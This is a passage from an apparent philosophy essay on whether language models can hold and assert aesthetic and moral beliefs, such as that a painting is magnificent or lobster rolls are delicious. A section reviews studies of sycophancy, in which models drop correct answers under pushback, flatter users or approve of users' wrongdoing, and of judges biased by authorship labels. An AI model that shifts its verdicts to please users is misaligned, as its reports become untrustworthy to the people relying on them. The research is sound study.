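Hopkins's example of a lapse is choosing a film. I can't see every film showing to find out which is best, and if I form no opinion, I will have to stay at home or choose at random. So I may rely on a friend's recommendation, at least until I have seen the film myself, after which her view should count for nothing. A chatbot asked to recommend a restaurant is in a similar position. It can't taste the lobster rolls, and it won't be much help if it has no opinion. If the norm lapses for the filmgoer, it probably lapses here too, so even Hopkins's pessimism may be compatible with a provisional belief that the rolls are delicious.

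Nguyen's case of van Gogh's *Irises* is harder for optimists. Suppose I have never seen the painting, but my art teacher tells me it is extraordinarily beautiful. Nguyen thinks something seems to have gone wrong if I come to believe this on my teacher's word alone. The teacher is presumably sincere and knows more about painting than I do, so it is difficult to explain the problem by saying she is unreliable.

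In the 2017 paper that contains this case, Nguyen proposes that beauty has two parts. One is the feeling a beautiful thing gives us, which we can know only by having it. The other is that the thing *merits* this response, which we can learn from other people. In his supporting example, a rich philistine buys a painting by Rothko or Pollock on an expert's advice, though he can't see anything in it himself. Nguyen thinks it would be ridiculous for the man to hang it in his bedroom on the grounds that he is confident it is beautiful, but reasonable for him to hang it in the local museum. On this view, I can learn from my teacher that *Irises* merits admiration, but not that it is beautiful in the full sense.

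*Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* objects that if beauty has both parts, knowing about merit alone isn't knowing about beauty. That seems correct, but the objection matters less for "magnificent" in our second example. Someone who calls the *Judith* magnificent may well mean that it deserves great admiration, and on Nguyen's own account she can learn that from a book.

Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, defends deference on aesthetic matters to people who are better qualified than we are, though not to just anyone. Her main example comes from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, in which Miss Beevor, a music teacher, is convinced that her untalented pupil Cordelia is a gifted violinist. A famous violin teacher hears Cordelia play and is appalled. Fileva thinks a reasonable person in Miss Beevor's place would conclude from his word that Cordelia is no genius.

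According to Fileva, we resist deferring about *Irises* because doing so is often against our interests. We like to think that we have good taste, and if we accept an expert's verdicts, we may not enjoy what we now believe to be good. We might then feel obliged to pretend, or enjoy our favourite television programmes less. These are prudential reasons, and they matter less when other people have something at stake. Miss Beevor has to decide whether to encourage Cordelia to pursue a career, so she ought to worry less about her own pride.

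I find Fileva's explanation plausible for some cases, such as giving up a cherished opinion, but less plausible for *Irises*, where I lose very little by agreeing with my teacher.

Part of the oddness may instead come from imagining that I then say outright that *Irises* is beautiful, as if I had seen it. As with Franzén's lobster rolls, the oddness mostly disappears if I say only that I *believe* the painting is beautiful.

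Most of these explanations also assume that the believer has an aesthetic life. Deference may harm such a person's pride, her independence or the development of her taste. But a chatbot can't taste lobster rolls, so it gives up none of the engagement Nguyen values when it relies on other people's judgments of them. Hopkins's Requirement is the main exception, because it concerns the grounds of a belief rather than its benefits to the believer. If the Requirement always holds, a model that has only picked up the verdict on the *Judith* has no right to believe it, and neither does the student.

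### Judgement by inference

We might also infer that something is beautiful. Cavedon-Taylor imagines an accomplished cellist, Ella, who looks at a score she has never played or heard. It is in a minor key and marked extremely slow. She has played many such pieces and always found them sombre, so she concludes that this one is sombre too. Her friend Noah, who is learning the trumpet, looks at a score for brass quintet in a major key, at a fairly lively tempo. He can't make much sense of it, and for no apparent reason he thinks, "this piece is sombre".

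If nothing but perception or feeling can justify an aesthetic judgement, Ella's is no better justified than Noah's. Cavedon-Taylor thinks this is clearly wrong, because Ella has a reason for her judgement and Noah has none. Sibley would object that slow music in a minor key might turn out to be solemn, peaceful or simply characterless. Mothersill similarly argues that even if we have found every kitten so far beautiful, the next one may be mangy or squashed by a car. Cavedon-Taylor replies that these cases show only that such inferences are fallible. Ella may have to change her mind when she plays the piece, but her judgement was still reasonable when she made it.

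The reply is compatible with Kant's denial that there are principles of taste. Kant was rejecting deductive arguments, whose premises would guarantee that the poem was beautiful. Ella's inference is inductive, like a forecast of rain from dark clouds, and needs only a correlation between certain features and sombreness. Artists rely on such correlations too. A painting teacher can tell a student that moving a figure will make the composition more dynamic, before either has seen the result.

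Cavedon-Taylor adds that we often defend our judgements by pointing to a work's colours, lines or rhythms. He argues that this would be a strange defence if those features didn't support the judgement. Sibley thought we point to such features to explain a work's qualities or to help others perceive them. Cavedon-Taylor accepts that we do both, but argues that one judgement can have several sources of support. If Ella plays the piece and hears that it is sombre, she has two good reasons to think so.

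Ella's case is convincing, but it supports inferences about sombreness better than inferences about magnificence. Very slow pieces in a minor key are often sombre, but large, violent Baroque paintings are often mediocre. To infer that the *Judith* is magnificent, we would probably need evidence beyond a list of its features, such as the quality of Gentileschi's other paintings. Ella also learned by listening that slow pieces in a minor key tend to be sombre. A model that inferred sombreness from a score would have learned this from what people wrote about music, so its inference would ultimately rest on their testimony.

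### What kind of ground is a training text?

A model's training data will often contain many texts about a famous painting, so its belief that the *Judith* is magnificent, if it has one, would usually be closer to a belief based on a consensus than to one based on a single critic's word. Published reviews can count as testimony even though the critics weren't addressing the model. On one broad definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Ernest Sosa, testimony can be a statement of someone's thoughts directed to the world at large, and this describes published reviews well.

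But a consensus is weaker evidence if the people who form it are unreliable, or if they copied each other. A hundred travel articles that repeat one guidebook's praise of a restaurant give us little more reason to believe it than the guidebook did. A human reader can sometimes notice the copying, or discount a review that the restaurant's owner seems to have written. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the words in all of these texts, whether or not the writers had eaten there. The model might learn to tell reliable reviewers from unreliable ones, since this could help it predict what they write, but the training objective doesn't require it to give more weight to the reliable ones.

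We might say that the model's ground for calling the food at Neptune Oyster delicious is a statistical regularity, since "delicious" tends to follow the restaurant's name. This regularity is evidence about the food only if what people write depends on how the food tastes. It is very weak evidence if reviewers call the lobster rolls delicious at almost every seafood restaurant, and stronger evidence if they use the word more often for restaurants with better food. The same is true of star ratings, which we usually think it's fine to rely on when choosing a restaurant. So being statistical doesn't disqualify the model's ground, though the quality of that ground will vary a good deal from one dish or painting to another.

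The lobster rolls raise a further difficulty because people's tastes in food differ. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* argues that aesthetic knowledge passes more easily between people who are alike. In its example, a machine creates an exact copy of a film critic called Quaid on Mars. The copy visits the volcano Olympus Mons and reports that it is beautiful. It seems that the Quaid on Earth can properly believe this, because he would have responded in almost exactly the same way. A diner can similarly trust a friend who shares her palate. A model has no palate for a reviewer to share, so it can learn from reviews what most diners enjoy, or what people with a certain user's tastes are likely to enjoy, but not what it would enjoy itself. The user probably wants to know what diners enjoy anyway, especially those with similar tastes.

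### Hume's true critics

If much depends on whose testimony we rely on, we need some idea of who the good critics are. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), Hume says they have "strong sense, united to delicate sentiment" (quoted in *on taste*, a blog post by the software company Brief). They must also have practice, compare works with one another and be free from prejudice. Hume thinks such people are rare and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

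The LessWrong post that casts language models as Hume's true critics credits them with practice and a basis for comparison because they have processed far more writing than anyone could read. It credits them with delicacy because they can detect subtle patterns of rhythm and allusion. It also considers them free of prejudice because they have no friendships or rivalries with artists.

For paintings and food, a language model has mostly compared descriptions rather than the things themselves. It may also have picked up its sources' prejudices. If most of the critics it learned from undervalued women painters, it could undervalue Artemisia Gentileschi by reproducing their judgments.

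The more serious problem is that Hume requires critics to feel something. In a passage that Fileva quotes, Hume explains that many people don't feel "the proper sentiment of beauty" because they lack delicacy of imagination. Delicacy matters to him because it enables a person to have the right feeling, so detecting patterns isn't enough. The LessWrong post accepts that models don't feel, but answers that they learn from the outcomes of human feeling, such as which poems people quote and which novels they praise. It describes a model as a mirror of judgement rather than its originator.

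That answer concedes most of the point. If ten critics have seen a painting and a model has learned what they wrote, the model doesn't add an eleventh opinion. A critic could read a new poem that nobody has reviewed and respond to it, but a model that only mirrored critics would have to extrapolate from what people had said about similar poems, much as Ella extrapolates from similar scores.

But a model doesn't have to be a true critic to have good grounds for an aesthetic belief. If the joint verdict of true critics is the standard of taste, then anyone who reliably knows that verdict has an excellent reason to accept it, whether or not they feel anything. So although Hume's theory counts against models being critics, it supports the view that a well-informed reader of critics can properly believe that the *Judith* is magnificent. People also hold aesthetic beliefs that don't match their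 feelings. Fileva describes a reader who judges that Virginia Woolf's novels have more literary merit than Joseph Conrad's, though she enjoys Conrad and gets no pleasure from Woolf.

### Moral testimony

The sentence "The treatment of those prisoners was cruel" depends on testimony in a different way. We can learn from a newspaper or a court record that guards beat the prisoners and kept them awake for days, and then we can usually judge for ourselves that the treatment was cruel. Fileva, borrowing a term from Sarah McGrath, calls testimony of this kind *impure*, because it contains descriptive information relevant to the verdict. A description of the beatings can contain nearly everything that makes them cruel, unlike a description of the *Judith*, which leaves out much of what makes the painting magnificent.

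Philosophers disagree about pure moral testimony. Suppose someone we trust tells us that a person was treated cruelly but gives no details. Wollheim's exemption for moral judgements suggests we can take their word. Fileva notes, however, that philosophers are at least as sceptical about testimony in ethics as in aesthetics. Julia Driver argues that aesthetic testimony is acceptable but moral testimony is not.

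Hills and McGrath's worry about moral testimony concerns understanding. A person who believes that the treatment was cruel only because a friend said so may be right, but she can't explain what was wrong with it and may not recognise similar cruelty elsewhere. The worry can't be that she didn't witness the treatment, since a judge who reads the records didn't witness it either. Others are less worried. Paddy McShane, for example, argues that depending on other people's moral testimony can be positively valuable.

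A model could be in either position. If its training data or the user's message describes what the guards did, it may have the same grounds for the verdict as the judge. If it has only learned that people call the episode cruel, its position is closer to Evelyn's on *Citizen Kane*. The sentence would be the same in both cases, but changing the details could help us tell them apart. If the model still called the treatment cruel after the user explained that the guards had only locked the doors at night, its verdict probably wouldn't rest on what the guards did.

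## Whether language models hold evaluative beliefs

A model's verdict on the prisoners could depend on what the guards did without being a belief. A smoke alarm's output also depends on the facts, but we don't think the alarm believes there is a fire. Some philosophers hold that a belief must be a state inside the system that represents how things are. Others hold that a system has beliefs if ascribing them to it explains its behavior well. On either view, we would expect a believer's opinions to be reasonably coherent and to respond to evidence.

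### Looking inside the network

Millière and Buckner give two conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Researchers test the first condition with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a feature from the network's activations. They test the second by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes to match. The best-known success is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move transcripts from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from its activations, and when they altered the activations to flip a square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board.

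Not every representation is a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) compare believing that one is head chef at a French restaurant with imagining it. If it is false, the belief is mistaken but the imagining is not, because beliefs are supposed to be true. They argue that a base model's internal states are only supposed to help predict text, so a false picture of the world would do that job well if it predicted the text better. Posttraining can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and those states can become beliefs.

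The argument works better for "Paris is in France" than for "This poem is moving". A rater can look up where Paris is. When she rates a verdict on a poem, she may reward it because she agrees with it or because it sounds perceptive or kind. Training would then select for verdicts that raters like, which are correct only if the raters have good taste. So even if Hofweber and colleagues are right, a chatbot could have beliefs about geography but something less than beliefs about poetry.

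Herrmann and Levinstein, whose proposal Millière and Buckner summarise, hold that a belief-like state should not only carry information that the model uses but also track the truth, cohere with the model's other states, and be readable in the same way across different subjects. Early probes did badly by this standard. In a 2024 experiment, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that had learned to tell true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes seem to have picked up something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple, affirmative sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia.

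It is hard even to say what it would mean for an evaluation to track the truth. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to emotion-like states in models. It finds good evidence that models use such states, but no direct analogue of accuracy, because whether an emotion is appropriate is a normative question. Beauty raises the same problem. To build a probe for magnificence, researchers would need a list of magnificent paintings, and the obvious way to get one is to ask critics. The probe might then detect only that critics praise a painting.

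### Explaining what models do

We could instead ask whether ascribing beliefs to a model helps us predict its behaviour. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) ascribe beliefs to chatbots freely. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They argue that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so if we are justified in saying that ChatGPT answers, we are justified in saying that it has both. They don't think its mistakes show otherwise, because children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults cling to beliefs against the evidence, but we don't conclude that they have no minds.

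Even if we accept all of this, we may not know what a chatbot believes about the *Judith*. If we ask whether the painting is magnificent and it answers "yes", it may believe that the painting is magnificent or only that critics say so, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that when he denies that language models literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the appropriate word for them, even where it would be for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word belongs originally to situations in which someone goes to find something out, such as whether a pot is full of water, and then adjusts what they say or do. A simple chatbot can't go and look in the pot. Shanahan thinks we need less caution as systems gain vision, web access and perhaps robot bodies. Many chatbots now accept photographs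 and search the web, so his reasons for caution have weakened for claims that a model can check in these ways. They are as strong as ever for claims about how a lobster roll tastes, because none of the additions he lists would enable a model to taste one.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests the predictive approach. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, forecasting the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them. For each case they used 16 differently worded prompts. In Werewolf, for example, they might ask the model in one prompt how likely a certain player is to be the werewolf, in another whether it would vote to eliminate that player, and in a third whether it would take a bet on it.

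From some of the answers, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the remaining answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where "logit" converts a probability into log-odds, and a and b are fixed for each prompt. This is a demanding test, because a model that was swayed by the wording of each prompt would have no single z that predicted its answers.

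For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the remaining answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in them. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. Smolin and Wilder conclude that the concept of belief is useful for predicting what highly capable models do, at least in settings like these.

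All of their cases have a factual answer, since a player either is or isn't the werewolf, but the same design could work for a poem. Researchers could ask a model to score the poem, decide whether it belongs in an anthology, and choose between it and another poem as a gift. If a single number predicted most of the answers, we would have some reason to say the model had an opinion of the poem. The results might be messier than in Werewolf, though. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) warns that different ways of questioning the same model about its values will give different results.

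### How firmly models hold what they believe

Consistency improves with scale on other tests too. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models lie, which requires first establishing what they believe. It reports that larger models more often give consistent answers to related questions.

Equally strong beliefs can differ in stability. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) imagine a model that gives the same support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of other claims x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which the probability of P given x stays above the model's threshold for belief. They estimated these probabilities with probes in 12 models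 of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs.

Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs of equal strength, the less stable ones changed more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. This suggests that models give way under pressure partly because the other claims they accept only weakly support the challenged belief, and not only because they tend to agree with users. The experiment covered only factual claims. Verdicts on poems may well be less stable than factual beliefs, since there is usually a reasonable case for a different verdict.

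### Praised or good?

These experiments make it reasonable to say that capable models have beliefs about some matters of fact. It doesn't follow that they have evaluative beliefs, because a model could call the *Judith* magnificent whenever someone asked while representing only the fact that critics praise it. People can distinguish a work's merit from its reputation, as when someone grants that everyone admires a film but insists that it is overrated.

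Researchers can test whether a model's verdict on a work depends on the work itself or on its reputation by hiding the reputation or attaching a false one. Several studies have done something like this with prose.

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) asked the model DeepSeek R1 to rate 30 texts, from the openings of famous novels to anonymous forum posts. In its written reasoning, the model identified the author or work for four of the five literary openings, so its ratings might have reflected fame rather than quality. Moëll then rewrote five famous passages to make them worse. The opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, "124 was spiteful", became "The house was bad" in the most degraded version. Across five runs, the fully degraded passages lost an average of 5.6 points out of 10.

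A fall of 5.6 points seems too large to have happened only because the model no longer recognised the passages and so stopped rewarding their fame. Moëll also wrote imitations of the novelists' styles about new characters and places. The model didn't name a source for any of these when Moëll checked its reasoning in the first run, yet they averaged 7.8 over the later runs, against 9.3 for the originals. The sample is small, and the imitations were presumably worse than the originals, so the study doesn't show how much recognition adds to a score. But it is fairly good evidence that the scores depend on the prose.

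The model's ratings may not depend on precise vocabulary in the way its reasoning suggests. Praise for precise words was common in that reasoning, yet replacing them with plain ones lowered the rating by only 0.4 points, while breaking up the sentence structure lowered it by 2.8. We therefore shouldn't treat the model's explanation as a record of how it reached its opinion. This doesn't show that the model has no opinion, since people can also be wrong about why they like something.

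In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people and 13 models chose which version better matched the intended style. Some saw the versions without authorship labels, some with correct labels, and some with the labels swapped.

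| How often judges chose GPT-4's version | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the authorship labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 percentage points and models' judgments by 34.3. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to explain the models' shift, because they showed much the same bias when the labels read only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Haverals and Martin also found that judges would praise a feature under one label and criticize it under the other.

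The judges in this experiment compared how well two passages fitted a style, not how beautiful they were. A label can also be legitimate evidence, since someone who thinks people write better than machines has a reason to expect more of a passage labelled as human. But once she has read the passage, the label should count for much less, as a friend's recommendation does once we have seen the film. By this standard, the people did imperfectly and the models considerably worse.

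*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports differences in scores that are harder to find a sensible reason for. Popov had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score the writing in four of his own unpublished documents. He changed only the filename, which suggested that the author was Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or suggested no author, and collected 152 scores for each combination of model, document and name. Labelling a document as a chatbot's work changed its score by only 0.1 to 0.2 points out of 10 on average, and in different directions for different models. The differences for single documents were sometimes much larger, up to 0.85 points for Sonnet.

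Argon, for example, scored an answer to an economics exam question 0.24 points higher when the filename named Chen rather than Sergey, but scored a passage from a popular book 0.35 points lower. A belief that Chen writes badly would have lowered both scores. The name may affect the scores without the model believing anything about Chen. That seems at least as likely as a stereotype, invented to fit the results, that Chen is good at economics and bad at lively prose.

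Other work suggests that models give names too much weight. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites Sun and colleagues' finding that model judges attend more closely to an authorship label than to the content. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a model reviewing identical scientific manuscripts gave them lower quality scores when they were attributed to less prestigious institutions.

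So the verdicts depend partly on the writing and partly on the name. Even a verdict that depended only on the writing might not be a belief about merit. When a model reads an unsigned poem, it may be estimating what critics would say about a poem like this. To show that it also represents whether the poem is good, we would want cases where its verdict differs from the one it expects from critics. For example, it might predict excellent reviews for a painting but rate the painting as not very good, keep to this when we reword the question, and act on it by sending a visitor who wants to see the best picture in the museum to a different room.

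None of these experiments tests for that. Praise and merit are closer on a view like Hume's, where the joint verdict of true critics is the standard of taste, but they can still differ because actual critics can be prejudiced or careless. A model that predicted actual critics' verdicts perfectly would therefore sometimes be wrong about what is good.

### When the user dislikes the poem

Suppose a user pastes in a poem and a language model calls it moving. The user replies that he finds it mawkish, and the model then says the poem is sentimental and its ending unearned. If a friend changed her judgment like this every time we disagreed with her, we would probably conclude that she had no opinions about poetry.

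But people also defer on matters of taste, often reasonably. A reader who respects a friend's judgement may look at the poem again and change her belief, deciding that it is mawkish after all. Another may go on liking the poem and keep her belief about it, but say otherwise to avoid an argument. Both readers had a belief about the poem before they deferred.

Models also defer to users on questions of fact, where deference is harder to excuse. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user too much. In one, models often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", which gave them almost no new evidence. In another, by Wang and colleagues, models agreed more often with a belief stated in the first person than with one stated in the third person.

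Wang's comparison would be a good test of the model's verdict on the poem. "I find it mawkish" and "My sister finds it mawkish" are about equally good evidence that the poem is mawkish. If the first changes the model's verdict and the second doesn't, the model is accommodating the user rather than learning from another reader. We could also compare how the model responds to a user who only expresses dislike and to one who points out that the last line is a cliché. Someone with a real opinion of the poem should usually be swayed more by the criticism of the last line.

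It would also help to check whether the model's other choices change along with its verdict. Later in the same conversation, the user might ask the model to choose three poems from a larger set for an anthology. If it includes the poem it has just criticised, the criticism was probably politeness. If it leaves the poem out, it may really have changed its mind, or it may still be trying to please the user. Starting a new conversation wouldn't settle the matter, because the objection would be missing and the model might naturally praise the poem again. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's apparent beliefs can shift as it reasons, so they suggest it is sometimes useful to ascribe a belief to a particular run of a model instead of to the model in general.

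In Jain and colleagues' experiment, models differed in how far they accommodated users. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot, and the researchers then had five models give personal advice with and without information about each student. Giving the model a summary of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1. Companies have since replaced these models, and the experiment tested personal advice rather than literary criticism, but the result suggests that the tendency to agree varies among language models.

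Cappelen and Dever would presumably say that an easily swayed believer is still a believer. That seems right up to a point. But if a model's verdict on a poem always agreed with the user's latest remark, we could predict the verdict from the remark alone. We would then lose the best reason for ascribing a belief about the poem to the model, which is that doing so helps us predict what it says.

### What the five sentences would state

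If capable models have beliefs, the sentence about the prisoners is the most likely of the five to state an evaluative belief, since a description can supply the grounds for it. The main worry is that the model's verdict might depend on who is asking as well as on what the guards did. In a study that Jain and colleagues describe, models approved of 42% of the behaviour that members of an online forum had judged wrong, when the person seeking advice had done it. A model might therefore be less likely to call the treatment cruel if the user had been one of the guards.

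To test the model's judgement that *Fountain* is witty, we could tell it about an artist who submitted a urinal to an exhibition whose organisers had not promised to accept every entry, but accepted this one without complaint. If the model still called the work witty, it would probably be repeating what people say about Duchamp.

There is much less to vary with the *Judith* and the lobster rolls. If we removed the reviews of Neptune Oyster, the model would have little evidence besides a menu and some prices. The model could believe that the painting is magnificent and the rolls delicious, but nothing in its behaviour would clearly distinguish these beliefs from the belief that critics and diners say so.

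The poem is the easiest of the five to test, because we can remove the author's name, spoil the best stanza or attribute the poem to a machine. Moëll's results suggest that the verdict would depend largely on the writing. But users often paste in their own poems, and a verdict given to the author is the least reliable sign of what the model believes.

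## Why "it is delicious" implies that the speaker has tasted it

Someone who calls the lobster rolls at Neptune Oyster delicious and then admits that she has never tried one sounds odd, even if she has read every review. Yet people may normally say what they have good grounds to believe. Hundreds of reviews may give a language model good grounds to believe that the rolls are delicious, so we might expect it to be entitled to say so.

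When someone says "it is delicious," hearers infer that she has tasted it. Philosophers and linguists call this the *acquaintance inference*. Most descriptions don't invite a similar inference. In *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, Ninan observes that someone can say the lobster rolls contain paprika because a reliable friend told her so, without implying that she has eaten one.

### Where the inference appears and disappears

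We assume that a speaker has tried the lobster rolls whether she says they are tasty or says they are *not* tasty. "Tasty" is therefore unlikely to simply entail that the speaker has tasted the thing, because denying a claim usually removes its entailments. For example, "Rex is a spaniel" entails that Rex is a dog, but "Rex is not a spaniel" doesn't.

Mothersill thought the inference was a conversational implicature, something a speaker suggests without saying it. Ninan replies with the example of a motorist who has run out of gas. If a passer-by tells him there is a gas station around the corner, he will assume it is open. But she can add that it is closed without sounding odd, and if she says there is no gas station around the corner, he assumes nothing about opening hours. In contrast, a speaker who says the lobster rolls are delicious sounds odd if she adds that she hasn't tasted them,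 and if she says they are not delicious, she still implies that she has.

Some wordings do remove the inference. Anand and Korotkova, in *Acquaintance content and obviation*, point out that a speaker can say a cake "must have been", "might have been", "probably was" or "apparently was" delicious and add that they never tasted it. Turkish has a suffix, *-miş*, for what the speaker has heard or inferred, and a Turkish speaker who has never eaten durian can call it good with the suffix but not without it. Ninan (2020), in *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste*, suggests that, in general, words that direct us to other possible situations, such as "must", "will" and "if", remove the inference, while "not", "or" and "every" don't. He expects exceptions.

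Soria-Ruiz, in *Expressive inferences & mighty obstacles*, argues that wordings like "must be" and "apparently" reverse the inference, so that they imply the speaker hasn't tasted the food. His example is kaassoufflé, a Dutch fried cheese snack. "I have tried kaassoufflé. It must be tasty" is as odd as "I have never tried kaassoufflé. It's tasty." In his view, this is because "must be" and "apparently" imply that the speaker isn't sure, and someone who has tasted a dish usually is sure whether it is tasty. He admits that people sometimes forget what a food tasted like. But a chatbot has never tasted anything, so when it says that the lobster rolls must be delicious, it correctly implies that it hasn't tried them.

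The inference that the speaker has tasted something doesn't depend on evaluation. In *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, Ninan (2024) gives the example "The soup tastes like it contains saffron", which implies that the speaker has tasted the soup but not that the soup is good or bad. Some words for things we perceive don't imply firsthand experience at all. In *A linguistic specification of aesthetic judgments*, Briesen imagines a friend describing her new bike, which we haven't seen. If she says it is yellow and elegant, we can tell other people that it is yellow, but only that it is *supposed* to be elegant.

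"The treatment of those prisoners was cruel" is also evaluative, but it doesn't suggest that the speaker witnessed the treatment. Soria-Ruiz, following Malte Willer and Christopher Kennedy, thinks moral words imply instead that the speaker has taken a practical stance. For example, it is odd to say "I have no opinion about whether to commit tax fraud. It's okay." If "cruel" behaves like "okay", a chatbot that calls the treatment cruel implies that it opposes such treatment, which may or may not be true.

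How much first-hand experience a speaker needs also varies. Anand and Korotkova think a speaker can call a film boring after watching the trailer or the first five minutes, but can't call a curry tasty after seeing only a recipe or a picture. Seeing other diners order it or reading reviews may be enough, though Anand and Korotkova report that people's judgements differ about these cases. Since a language model relies on reviews, some hearers may accept "The lobster rolls are delicious" from a chatbot even if they hold it to the same standard as a person.

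The statement about the poem in (5) presumably implies that the speaker has read it, and a model that has received the text has done so at least in a thin sense. It is less clear what experience calling *Fountain* witty implies, but Briesen allows for experience that isn't perceptual, as when someone calls a proof elegant after working it out in his head. If thinking about the idea of *Fountain* counts as experiencing it, a person who has only heard the story may call it witty without misleading anyone.

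### Speaking for someone else's taste

Suppose someone asks how Sue's vacation in Sardinia is going, and her friend answers that the seafood is delicious and she loves the beaches. As Ninan notes, we infer that Sue has tasted the seafood, but not that her friend has. Linguists call this use of "delicious" exocentric, or *other-centred*, because the food is delicious to someone other than the speaker.

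Anand and Korotkova give the example of food for a cat called Hobbes. An owner who would never taste the food can say "Hobbes's new food is tasty", but it would be odd to add that no cat has tried it yet. The owner can say that the food "must be" or "will be" tasty even if no cat has tried it. So the acquaintance inference still holds on an other-centred reading, but we infer that a cat, rather than the speaker, has tasted the food.

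This reading seems to suit chatbots. If "delicious" means delicious to the people who eat at Neptune Oyster, the model's sentence implies only that those people have tasted the lobster rolls, which is true. But a chatbot may also invent a dish of lobster, peaches and miso and call it delicious when perhaps nobody has ever eaten it. On an other-centred reading, that is as odd as calling cat food delicious when no cat has tried it. The model ought to say that the dish *will* be delicious, or should be.

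### Asserting only what one knows

In 2014 Ninan explained the acquaintance inference by combining two principles. One is the knowledge norm of assertion, defended by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, which requires us to assert only what we know. The other is a version of Wollheim's acquaintance principle that concerns knowledge of taste. We can then derive the inference as follows:

1. A speaker asserts that the lobster rolls are tasty.
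2. Speakers must assert only what they know, and we assume this speaker is trying to comply.
3. So she knows that the lobster rolls are tasty.
4. Generally speaking, a person can know whether lobster rolls are tasty only if she has tasted one.
5. So she has tasted one.

The derivation also works for "not tasty", because step 4 is about knowing *whether* the rolls are tasty. It doesn't work for "probably tasty", because the principle doesn't require us to taste a thing to know that it is probably tasty. The derivation explains why the speaker can't add that she has never tried the rolls. She would be admitting that she doesn't know what she has just asserted, as if she had said "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining."

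If models can assert anything, a model that says lobster rolls are tasty breaks the norm in step 2. It has never tasted one, so by step 4 it doesn't know that they are tasty. What it says may still be true, like a lucky guess presented as knowledge.

The words "generally speaking" allow for exceptions, and the model may be one. Ninan conjectures that any situation in which people may properly call a food tasty without having tried it is one in which they can know that it is tasty without having tried it. Perhaps anyone who has read ten thousand consistent reviews is in such a situation. But then a human who had read the same reviews would also know that the rolls are delicious, and it would be hard to explain why she sounds odd when she says so outright.

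Step 4 is the weak point. Ninan acknowledged that he hadn't explained why knowledge about taste should require tasting when we can know so much else from testimony. Optimists about aesthetic testimony would deny that judgements of beauty require first-hand experience, but according to Briesen they agree with pessimists that we shouldn't call something beautiful if we haven't experienced it. If they are right on both points, a lack of knowledge can't explain why doing so sounds odd.

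One of Anand and Korotkova's examples also seems to be a problem for step 4. They find nothing wrong with "I know that climbing the Half Dome is amazing. We should do it" when said by someone who hasn't climbed it. If that speaker really knows this, a person can know that a climb is amazing without having made it. A defender of step 4 could reply that "I know" here only expresses confidence.

Ninan himself later objected to the derivation, using longer sentences. In an example he adapts from Fabrizio Cariani, a wedding guest says that either the moussaka or the lasagna is delicious, but that he couldn't tell which was which. We infer that he has tasted at least one of them. By the knowledge norm, he knows that one or the other is delicious. But step 4 applies only if he knows whether a particular dish is tasty. He doesn't know that about either dish, so the derivation stops there.

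In 2024 Ninan rejected a possible repair, a rule that a person knows an either-or claim about taste only if she knows one of its halves. One reason was that a guest can know that one of two dishes is delicious without knowing which. The rule would also imply that anyone who says "Either the crème caramel is delicious or it isn't" has tasted the crème caramel, but a person can say this without having tasted it.

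"Nothing on the dessert table is delicious" raises a similar problem for the knowledge-based explanation, because it implies that the speaker has tasted everything on the table. The most natural extension of that explanation predicts only that she doesn't *know* anything on the table to be delicious, which would be true of someone who had just walked into the room.

These objections show that the two principles together don't explain all the data, though they don't refute either one. A chatbot that summarises a menu could easily produce sentences like these. Ninan now prefers an expressivist explanation, on which someone who calls a food delicious expresses her liking for its taste.

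### A condition on the meaning of "tasty"

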